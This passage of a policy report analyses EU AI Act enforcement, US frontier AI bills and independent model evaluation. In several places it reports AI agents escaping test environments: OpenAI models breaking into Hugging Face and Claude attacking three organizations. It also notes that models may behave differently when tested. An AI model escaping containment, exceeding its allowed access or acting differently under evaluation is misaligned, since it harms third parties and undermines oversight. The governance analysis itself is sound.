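The Commission must give the developer its reasons and normally at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. If the developer offers adequate safeguards during talks, the Commission can make the offer binding and end the matter. Fines go up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a procedural draft that would let companies see the case file only through outside advisers in cases about AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

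A developer usually has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The judges can change a fine as they see fit, but on complex technical questions they look mainly for clear errors, inaccurate facts and inadequate reasons. A developer probably could not challenge an alert, because EU courts generally review only acts with binding legal effects. For the same reason, probably no one could sue if the AI Office closed an alert.

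### The first four months

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers and covered security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

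A harder case had already come up in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that its model Claude had attacked three organizations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* traces Claude's attacks to Irregular, a firm Anthropic used for testing, whose configuration mistake gave Claude real internet access in what should have been a simulation.

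Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. The panel then helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said the office had sent specific questions on 6 November, and admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

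The replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work mention no qualified alert. The panel got its questions to the companies without one, which suggests that informal advice works well while the AI Office wants to hear it, and that an alert would matter more if the office did not.

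The case may depend on whether the Act applies at all. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. But the exemption is broad, and lawyers have already questioned the Commission's reading. Expert findings about what the agents did could not settle the matter, because it also depends on what "testing" means in the Act, which scientists cannot establish.

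### Certificates and outside evaluations

The Act also relies on private assessors, but their power varies widely. A notified body is an organization, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to check products against EU rules. Companies cannot legally sell some high-risk AI systems without its certificate. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules on general-purpose models, calls for developers to bring in outside evaluators, but the right to sell a model does not depend on their findings.

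| | Notified body | Outside evaluator under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses | Some high-risk AI systems | Models with systemic risk |
| Usually chosen and paid by | The company selling the system | The developer |
| Approved by | A national authority | No authority |
| If the finding is bad | No certificate, so no lawful sale | The developer must take it into account |

Few AI systems will need an outside check by a notified body. Companies that sell AI for hiring, credit scoring or marking exams can check their own compliance. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need a notified body if the company has not fully followed official technical standards or if none exist. Notified bodies also have a role where AI is part of a product that already needs an outside check under other safety laws.

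The rules for high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That leaves time to learn from Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their approved auditors, and the auditors invented readings. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent and national authorities to monitor them, but it usually lets a company choose which one assesses its system. A system needs a certificate to be sold, but national regulators can still act against a certified system that turns out to be dangerous.

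The Code calls for developers to have qualified outsiders evaluate each relevant systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed or the developer has looked for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the added uncertainty. The developer also defines the level of risk it will accept and decides whether the results fall within it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the Code, but Meta has not.

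Article 55 requires evaluations that meet the state of the art but does not require outsiders to perform them, although Virkkunen has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act. To hold Meta to outside testing, the Commission would have to argue that a purely internal evaluation falls short of the state of the art.

The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators' qualifications and independence. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organizations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Financial independence is difficult when the developer pays the evaluator, and paying evaluators from a central fund like Gujarat's would address that problem more directly than a score.

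### Meroni and the limits on delegation

American judges mainly ask whether an accountable official controls the assessor, while the EU's Court of Justice has concentrated on how much discretion the assessor has, beginning with a case about scrap metal. In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community charged steelmakers that used scrap and spent the money subsidizing imported scrap. Its executive, the High Authority, let two private bodies in Brussels run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill.

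The court ruled for Meroni in 1958. It held that an EU executive may delegate clearly defined powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make economic policy, because that would shift responsibility away from the institution the treaty had chosen. The High Authority had said that it adopted the two bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them, and the court took this as evidence of a real transfer of power. A clause that required the Commission to adopt an expert panel's conclusions could be seen as the same kind of transfer.

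*Romano* (1981) concerned the exchange rate a Belgian insurer used to calculate an Italian worker's pension. The insurer had relied on a decision by a committee of government representatives that coordinated social security for migrants. The court held that the Council, where member governments legislate, could not empower such a committee to make acts with the force of law. The committee's decisions could help authorities apply EU rules but could not bind them to a method or an interpretation.

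The court relaxed these limits in January 2014. Britain had challenged a law that let the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The court upheld the law because the agency could act only if a threat to markets or financial stability crossed borders and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. The agency also had to consult other bodies and review its measures regularly. On *Romano*, the court noted that the EU treaties now expressly let courts review agencies' binding acts, which implies that agencies may adopt them.

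Expert findings can therefore bind in EU law if the legislature defines the question narrowly enough. A law that fixes the test and the failing score in advance, which is the safer design for Congress, would probably be lawful in the EU too, even if the Commission had to accept an agency's report of the result. A rule requiring the Commission to withdraw any model the panel considers too dangerous would probably be unlawful, because the panel would have no criteria for weighing public safety against the model's economic value. The panel would also have a weaker case than the markets authority did, because it is an advisory group rather than an agency.

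Legislators can avoid the question by providing for expert advice but leaving the decision to the Commission, as they did in the AI Act. EU medicines law is similar. The European Medicines Agency gives an opinion on a new drug, and the Commission decides whether to approve it. Unlike the AI Act, medicines law also requires the Commission to attach a detailed explanation if it intends to depart from the opinion.

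### Should an alert bind the Commission more tightly?

Supporters of a stronger rule can argue that US trade pressure may influence how the Commission responds to alerts. Most of the leading developers are American. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". A Commission facing tariffs would have a reason to find an alert unconvincing, and the regulation would not require it to explain its decision. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. If that is right, a duty to act on alerts would help the Commission as well as the panel, because the Commission could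 tell the US government that it had no choice.

A second argument is that an office short of specialists is poorly placed to overrule 60 experts. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governing AI agents takes deep technical knowledge and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide.

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that scientists should not exercise public power simply because they are scientists. The EU's lower court took this view in 2002, when it rejected Pfizer's challenge to a Council ban on using one of the company's antibiotics in animal feed. A scientific committee had concluded that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk, but the court observed that the committee had neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility. The court also required an institution that departs from scientific advice to give reasons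 of a comparable scientific standard. The European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, but it has no such power over the panel.

Another reason for caution is that the tests are immature. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) argue for common standards partly on the evidence that a model's results can change with the wording of the questions or the structure of the test. They also warn that rigid standards could do harm as methods change. In November 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts for advice on how to evaluate the riskiest models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

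The reply argues persuasively against letting an alert decide whether a model stays on the market. The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk to issue an alert, and it doesn't have to hear from the developer first. Those rules are sensible for starting an inquiry but bad for taking a model off the market.

They do not justify letting the AI Office close an alert without explaining why. The EU could require the office to publish its reasons, with trade secrets removed, and to send the developer a formal request for information if the office has not answered the panel within two weeks. Neither change would give the panel discretion over economic policy, so *Meroni* should be no obstacle. A developer that received an unnecessary request would lose some staff time. It would be worth letting more of the panel see the confidential evidence before adding either duty.

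## The United States in 2026: the FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The US government has restricted an AI model with less process than the European Commission, which must normally hear from the developer first. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days. The department published no assessment, so outsiders could not check what danger it saw in the model or whether 19 days was the right length.

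Most of what the Trump administration asks of AI developers is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary government testing of new models. The President signed it a few days before 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

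Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline, though what happened in June may discourage companies from missing it. No federal license for AI auditors exists yet, so developers can hire whomever they choose.

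Several bills in Congress would replace these arrangements with legal duties. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has the most detailed public text of them. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

### Whom the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

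| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor each year to check compliance |
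| Very large | Over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI | Hire an independent verification organization |

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body, licensed by the Commerce Department, that assesses how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The annual auditor has the narrower job of checking whether the developer complied with its own framework. Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether each model can help with bioweapons but sets a very high threshold for acting on the results. If the company runs the tests, the auditor can truthfully report that it complied. The IVO would have to judge whether the threshold is too high.

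Only the richest developers need an IVO. A company with $4 billion in revenue could train an equally dangerous model and face nothing stricter than the audit. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. The computation threshold is also a poor measure of danger, and the bill lets officials raise it but not lower it.

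The IVO assesses whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, a cyberattack or other serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

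To apply that standard, an IVO has to forecast disasters and benefits and weigh them against each other, deciding, for example, how many new medicines would justify a 1 percent chance of a deadly cyberattack. The mid-Atlantic fishery council sets its own risk tolerance and leaves scientists to apply it, but the FRONTIER Act has the IVO both set the tolerance and apply it, unless the department's rules narrow those tasks.

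The bill covers models that a company uses only in-house. This is an advantage over the EU's AI Act, whose exemption for research and testing may complicate the Commission's case against OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Winning and losing a license

The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the IVOs. Each applicant would have to submit a plan that names the tests and methods it will use, explains how it will keep them up to date and how it will prescribe fixes, and lists its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications.

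The Under Secretary may grant a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses reach the acceptable level. On a strict reading, no applicant could qualify, because an assessor can find a problem but cannot make the developer fix it. The department would presumably read the words more generously.

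An IVO loses its license if the Under Secretary finds that its plan was misleading, that it seriously departed from the plan, that it is no longer independent, that its methods are obsolete or that it broke its duties under the act. It also loses its license if models it verified turn out to fall short of the standard, unless it can show that it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make.

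This defense gives an IVO a good reason to report possible weaknesses, and probably to report too many. Listing many of them in every report is easy for the IVO and may save its license later. If every report contains forty warnings, officials will find it hard to pick out the few that matter.

Losing its license is also the main risk an IVO faces. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury that an IVO caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Companies could not sue an IVO over property losses, even losses of billions of dollars. By definition, an IVO that followed the act and the department's rules has not committed willful misconduct.

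Some immunity is reasonable, because a firm of fifty testers could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few firms might apply without it. But the bill forbids IVOs to make material misrepresentations and sets no fine for doing so. The fines in that part of the bill, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply only to developers, although general laws on false statements to the government might apply to IVOs.

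The bill also does not say who assigns an IVO to a developer, so the developer would choose. It bars the annual auditor's fee from depending on the result, but leaves payment of IVOs to the Under Secretary's rules on conflicts of interest, despite the evidence from Gujarat that an assessor's honesty depends heavily on who chooses and pays it. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, similar to Gujarat's re-checks, but the bill does not require any. A re-check by the same IVO would also be worth much less than one by a competitor.

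The duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that has capacity to take a client. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a license. An administration that disliked the law could therefore prevent the duty from ever taking effect by licensing no IVOs.

### From report to referral

An IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot read the report and ask for softer wording before officials see it, though it could still lobby the IVO while the work is under way. The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. If the developer limits that access, the report must describe the limits.

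Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a company's defenses against the theft of its models are too weak, and recommends three changes. By 15 March the company must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days, until 22 March at the latest, to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the company must send the Under Secretary the opinion and a summary of the findings. It must also publish a redacted version of the report.

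If the opinion is that the company's plans are inadequate, the bill sets no further step. The company has met its duty by describing its plans, and the next regular report may not come until 1 September. (The IVO must send an extra report within seven days if it decides that an earlier finding of adequate safety no longer holds, and a similar exchange follows.)

The department might be able to turn some recommendations into orders, because the Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But that phrase appears in a list of rules about IVOs and may refer to an IVO's own failings. A company that adds a recommended change to its published framework must then follow it or face a fine, which gives cautious companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

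If an IVO determines that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. The Secretary "may" then issue an emergency order, but the bill does not require the Secretary to reply, to act by any date or to explain a refusal.

| Step | Deadline | Who is bound | What stays optional |
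|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment report | At least every six months | The IVO | Whether the developer adopts the recommendations |
| Developer's reply | 14 days after the report | The developer | How much it promises to fix |
| Opinion on the reply | 7 days after the reply | The IVO | Whether anything follows from a bad opinion |
| Summary and opinion to the Under Secretary | 30 days after the report | The developer | Whether the Under Secretary responds |
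| Referral of imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours after the finding | The IVO | Whether the Secretary acts |
| Emergency order | None | The developer, once it receives the order | Whether the Secretary issues or renews it |

None of the many duties in the table requires a government official to accept a finding. The developer faces a loose form of comply-or-explain, but the IVO's finding is only advice to the government. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, must at least evaluate an alert from its scientific panel and decide what to do about it.

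Because the finding has little force, the private body decides nothing, and the bill should have little trouble with the Supreme Court's rules on giving government power to private bodies. But those rules would probably also let a referral suspend the model by default, as long as the Secretary could overrule the referral.

States may fill some of the gap. State attorneys general who sign up can receive the IVO's reports and referrals, so a warning that the Secretary ignored might still reach the press. The states could sue a developer that broke the reporting rules, but the bill gives them no power to suspend a model.

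### The Secretary's orders

The bill lets the Secretary issue an emergency order without a referral if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The order can apply to any frontier developer, including one too small to need an IVO. It can stop or limit a model's development, release or internal use, and it extends to modified versions of the model. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

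The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a chance of disaster, so read literally, the definition covers a present chance of a disaster that could be years away. Courts would probably give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but a Secretary who wanted to act early could argue for the literal reading.

The process has two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination, but the Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. It can be renewed any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding.

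A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but also appoints the hearing officer and makes the ruling. If both sides use all their time, the ruling comes on day 40 and the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. If the Secretary has not ruled by day 45, the provisional order lapses and the Secretary can no longer issue a final order.

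Except on constitutional grounds, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order follows it. A federal district court in Washington can then set the final order aside if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying that test usually defer to agencies on technical questions.

The requirement for technical evidence is weaker than it should be. A final order needs a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, which the assessment must then apply. A Secretary who publishes no methods therefore never has to prepare an assessment. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, the department's specialist, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

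The bill would change some of the rules that applied in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Section 8 would become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an order issued any other way. But an official who relied on another ground, such as export control, could still argue that the section did not apply.

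But a 19-day suspension would fall well within the time allowed for a provisional order. The Secretary would have to tell the developer the preliminary basis for the order and notify Congress within three days. The bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind an order. If the Secretary lifted a provisional order early, the public would learn why it had ended but not necessarily what tests had led to it. The order would also end before a court could review whether it was justified.

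Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and supports the bill, wants the government to have more power to press companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That would fix the weakest point in the design. As the bill stands, an IVO can report for years that a company's safeguards are inadequate, but the federal government can restrict the company's AI model because of its dangers only in an emergency.

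### What changed in November

As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named the laws it had in mind, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Illinois matters most here because it has already enacted SB 315, which, as Tam notes in *United States*, requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028. The July bill would have barred Illinois from enforcing that requirement and replaced it with the federal audit.

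Industry groups want a single national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. A developer facing many different audits has a real complaint, especially if each state requires its own tests. But few of those bills can have been about frontier models, and the July text would have preempted the states' audits before anyone knew whether the federal ones worked. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft on which the bill was based the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state law made it harmful on balance.

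On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would displace only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. Illinois could then keep its audits to the extent that they protect the public better than the federal version, and the two sides would no doubt litigate whether they do. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Judging by Hashim and colleagues' account, the revised bill still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three main bills. Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December, although Trahan said they were still talking. Trahan may have gained the support of safety advocates but lost Obernolte, the bill's main Republican.

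### The rival bills

The American AI Security Act would give a technical finding more force than the FRONTIER Act does. Developers could generally release a model only if they followed the recommendations of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and cybersecurity agency. If the NSA's review were late, the release could proceed, so a developer could not lose a year to a slow review. But if the NSA had too few reviewers, it would let dangerous models through, most often when companies released several models at once.

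Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The bill also relies on IVOs. An IVO's doubts would count for more than under the FRONTIER Act because the regulator could stop a release by withholding approval, without having to prove an emergency or act before a release date.

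In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy have a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes the Act as a minimum that states may exceed.

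The draft also gives new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI could require companies to state limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep to those limits. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three bills, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once, so for more than a year the government could stop a model without the evaluators who are supposed to identify which models should be stopped.

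Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developers they assess, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The government could then stop the model only by convincing a judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

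The 72 hours run from the end of the assessment in Anthropic's draft and from the IVO's determination in the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who discovered a serious danger in the second week of a three-month assessment could apparently wait until the assessment was finished.

Requiring judicial review before the order protects a company from a Secretary with a grudge, but it also makes a generalist judge weigh disputed test results while the model is still running. The FRONTIER Act provides review only after the order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic had already told Politico that the draft reflected proposals it had advocated since June and that Congress should adopt them.

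On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that includes mandatory safety tests, government power to block unsafe models and independent evaluators with "employee-like access", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, and states could set stricter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On these points the outline is closer to the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals than to the draft Anthropic had been showing to Congress.

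| Bill | Who assesses | Who decides | If the decider does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An IVO that the developer hires | The Commerce Secretary | The model stays available |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The NSA, in most cases | The release may proceed |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | A regulator in the Commerce Department | No release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | A model that meets federal standards can go ahead |
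| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators whom the developer may pay | A judge | The model stays available |

The last column may matter most. Four of the five proposals permit the model if the government is too distracted or understaffed to act. Only the MONITOR Act makes the developer wait, so developers will probably ask for a deadline like the one that applies to the NSA.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with no assessor involved. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and only systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)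 points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have applied to the case that prompted it. It also lets the department act only after someone has suffered an incident.

None of these proposals is law. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AP reports that President Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

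### Private or government evaluators?

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts leave testing to licensed private bodies, while the SAFE AI draft gives it to the government. The disagreement is partly about capacity. Fathom argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation can. On this view, competing private verifiers will improve their methods, whereas a statute would fix one method. Private firms can also hire quickly and offer pay closer to that of AI companies.

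The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for private assessors, suggests they are less necessary because there are only roughly five frontier developers, and government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry. The small number of developers gives this some support. Gujarat's regulator had to monitor thousands of plants, whereas five developers reporting on the FRONTIER Act's schedule would produce ten regular reports a year. Each would require many specialists, but a government could plausibly hire enough if Congress paid for it.

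Congress has to fund CAISI's reviews first. The institute also warns that a requirement for government review is only as strong as CAISI's ability, in staff and tools, to keep up with new models. If reviewers fall behind, they will either delay every release or approve most of them without careful review.

A government that outsources testing to private verifiers because it lacks experts still needs some, though fewer than if it did the testing itself. The Under Secretary must decide whether each applicant's methods are adequate, notice when they become obsolete and revoke a license when the work is poor. Officials who know too little to test a model themselves will struggle to make these judgments.

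The small number of developers also weakens Fathom's argument about competition. Verifiers would compete for about five customers, so a strict verifier that lost one would have few others to turn to and could go out of business. More competition did not clearly make credit ratings more accurate, even though the rating agencies had thousands of clients. Fathom answers that the government can revoke the license of a verifier whose work fails in practice. That threat would help, but a lenient verifier could collect fees for several years before being found out.

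Access to classified information gives government evaluators an advantage. The FRONTIER Act covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and much of the information needed to judge whether a model's advice on them is dangerous is classified. An evaluator without clearance can establish that a model answered a question about a warhead, but it may take someone with clearance to say whether the answer would work. Government laboratories already employ people with clearance, but the Act makes no provision for clearing an IVO's staff.

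Supporters of private evaluators can reply that defense contractors hold clearances too, and that the bill lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to specialists. But clearances take time, and an IVO that needs one to finish a report may have to miss its deadline or leave a gap. For cyberattacks, the difference may be smaller, because private security firms have long experience of finding flaws and much of the evidence is public. Some companies may also trust a contractor bound by a confidentiality agreement with their own secrets more than a government official who might later regulate them.

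Private verifiers depend on the companies that hire them, and government evaluators depend on the administration, so neither side can claim that its evaluators are fully independent. The health secretary left the preventive services panel idle for more than a year, and managers at the FAA overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request. A White House that wanted a model released, or wanted to punish its maker, could pressure government evaluators in the same way. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff favors "truly independent monitors" inside the companies, but their independence would depend more on who could fire them than on where they worked.

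Having one party hire the evaluators and another pay them would help with both problems. Congress could keep private evaluators but adopt Gujarat's random assignment and central payment. It could also let evaluators publish their findings without the department's permission, so that the public would know if the Secretary disregarded a warning. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and a short amendment could extend that fee to pay for IVOs.

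An amendment of this kind will be easier to pass before the market for auditors forms. Developers that meet the White House's deadline will have chosen their auditors by New Year's Day, and both groups may then ask Congress to license the arrangement they already have.

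## How capability and risk assessments differ from macroeconomic ones

Evaluators under an AI law would have to make a harder kind of finding than the IMF's finding about India, whoever employs them. The IMF reported a sum of money that a central bank had already counted. An AI evaluator has to work out what a model could do if someone tried hard enough to make it, and the model may behave differently during the test than in ordinary use.

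### Units, records and cross-checks

Statisticians count a country's reserves using a common manual, the IMF's Balance of Payments Manual, first published in 1948. It defines reserves as foreign assets that the country's monetary authorities control and can readily use. A loan to another government does not count if it can't be called in for ten years. Economists who disagree about a country's total can look up the rule.

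AI evaluators have no such manual. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act requires developers to run state-of-the-art tests but gives little guidance on what those are. The main American framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for documented tests but sets no standard for how much testing is enough. Small details can then change a result. A model trained on conversations in one format may do badly when the tester uses another. If the instructions leave out a file name that the grading program expects, the test mostly measures whether the model can guess it. The research group Epoch AI has begun checking benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the group verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge another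 four.

The IMF and AI evaluators both rely on records kept by the party they assess. But most of a central bank's reserves are deposits and bonds held abroad, and a foreign bank or treasury has a matching entry for each. No outsider has a matching entry for an AI model, because the developer holds the model, the training records and the results of its internal tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Anthropic risk report it examined relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, which is good access by the standards of the field. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to go further and embed evaluators from several organizations. These evaluators would have access comparable to that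 of the company's own risk teams, but they would still check the company's records mainly against its other records.

A government can publish its reserves to the nearest million without making the figure less accurate, but publishing test questions can make later scores less accurate, because developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) therefore recommends publishing the procedures and keeping the questions secret. Some results are also dangerous to publish, such as a list of the weapons questions a model answered correctly, and others are commercially sensitive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, its public account left out some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about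 risk. If a regulator were bound by conclusions like these, rival companies and worried citizens would have to accept them without seeing the reasons.

### How long a result stays valid

The WTO panel asked the IMF about India's reserves as of a single date, so later changes in the reserves did not affect the answer. An AI test result covers only the configuration tested, and developers change configurations often. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes that regulators treat a test result as a failure rate for one frozen configuration in a stated mix of uses, valid until a stated expiry date. Any change to the configuration would make the result expire early.

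A negative result can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing. A model that could not break into a network in March may succeed in June because someone has written better tools for it. Positive results last longer, because a model that has broken in can presumably do so again until somebody retrains it, restricts it or repairs the network.

The tests wear out too. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a test question is most useful when it is about as hard as the best models can manage, and it loses value as it leaks. They write its power to tell models apart as:

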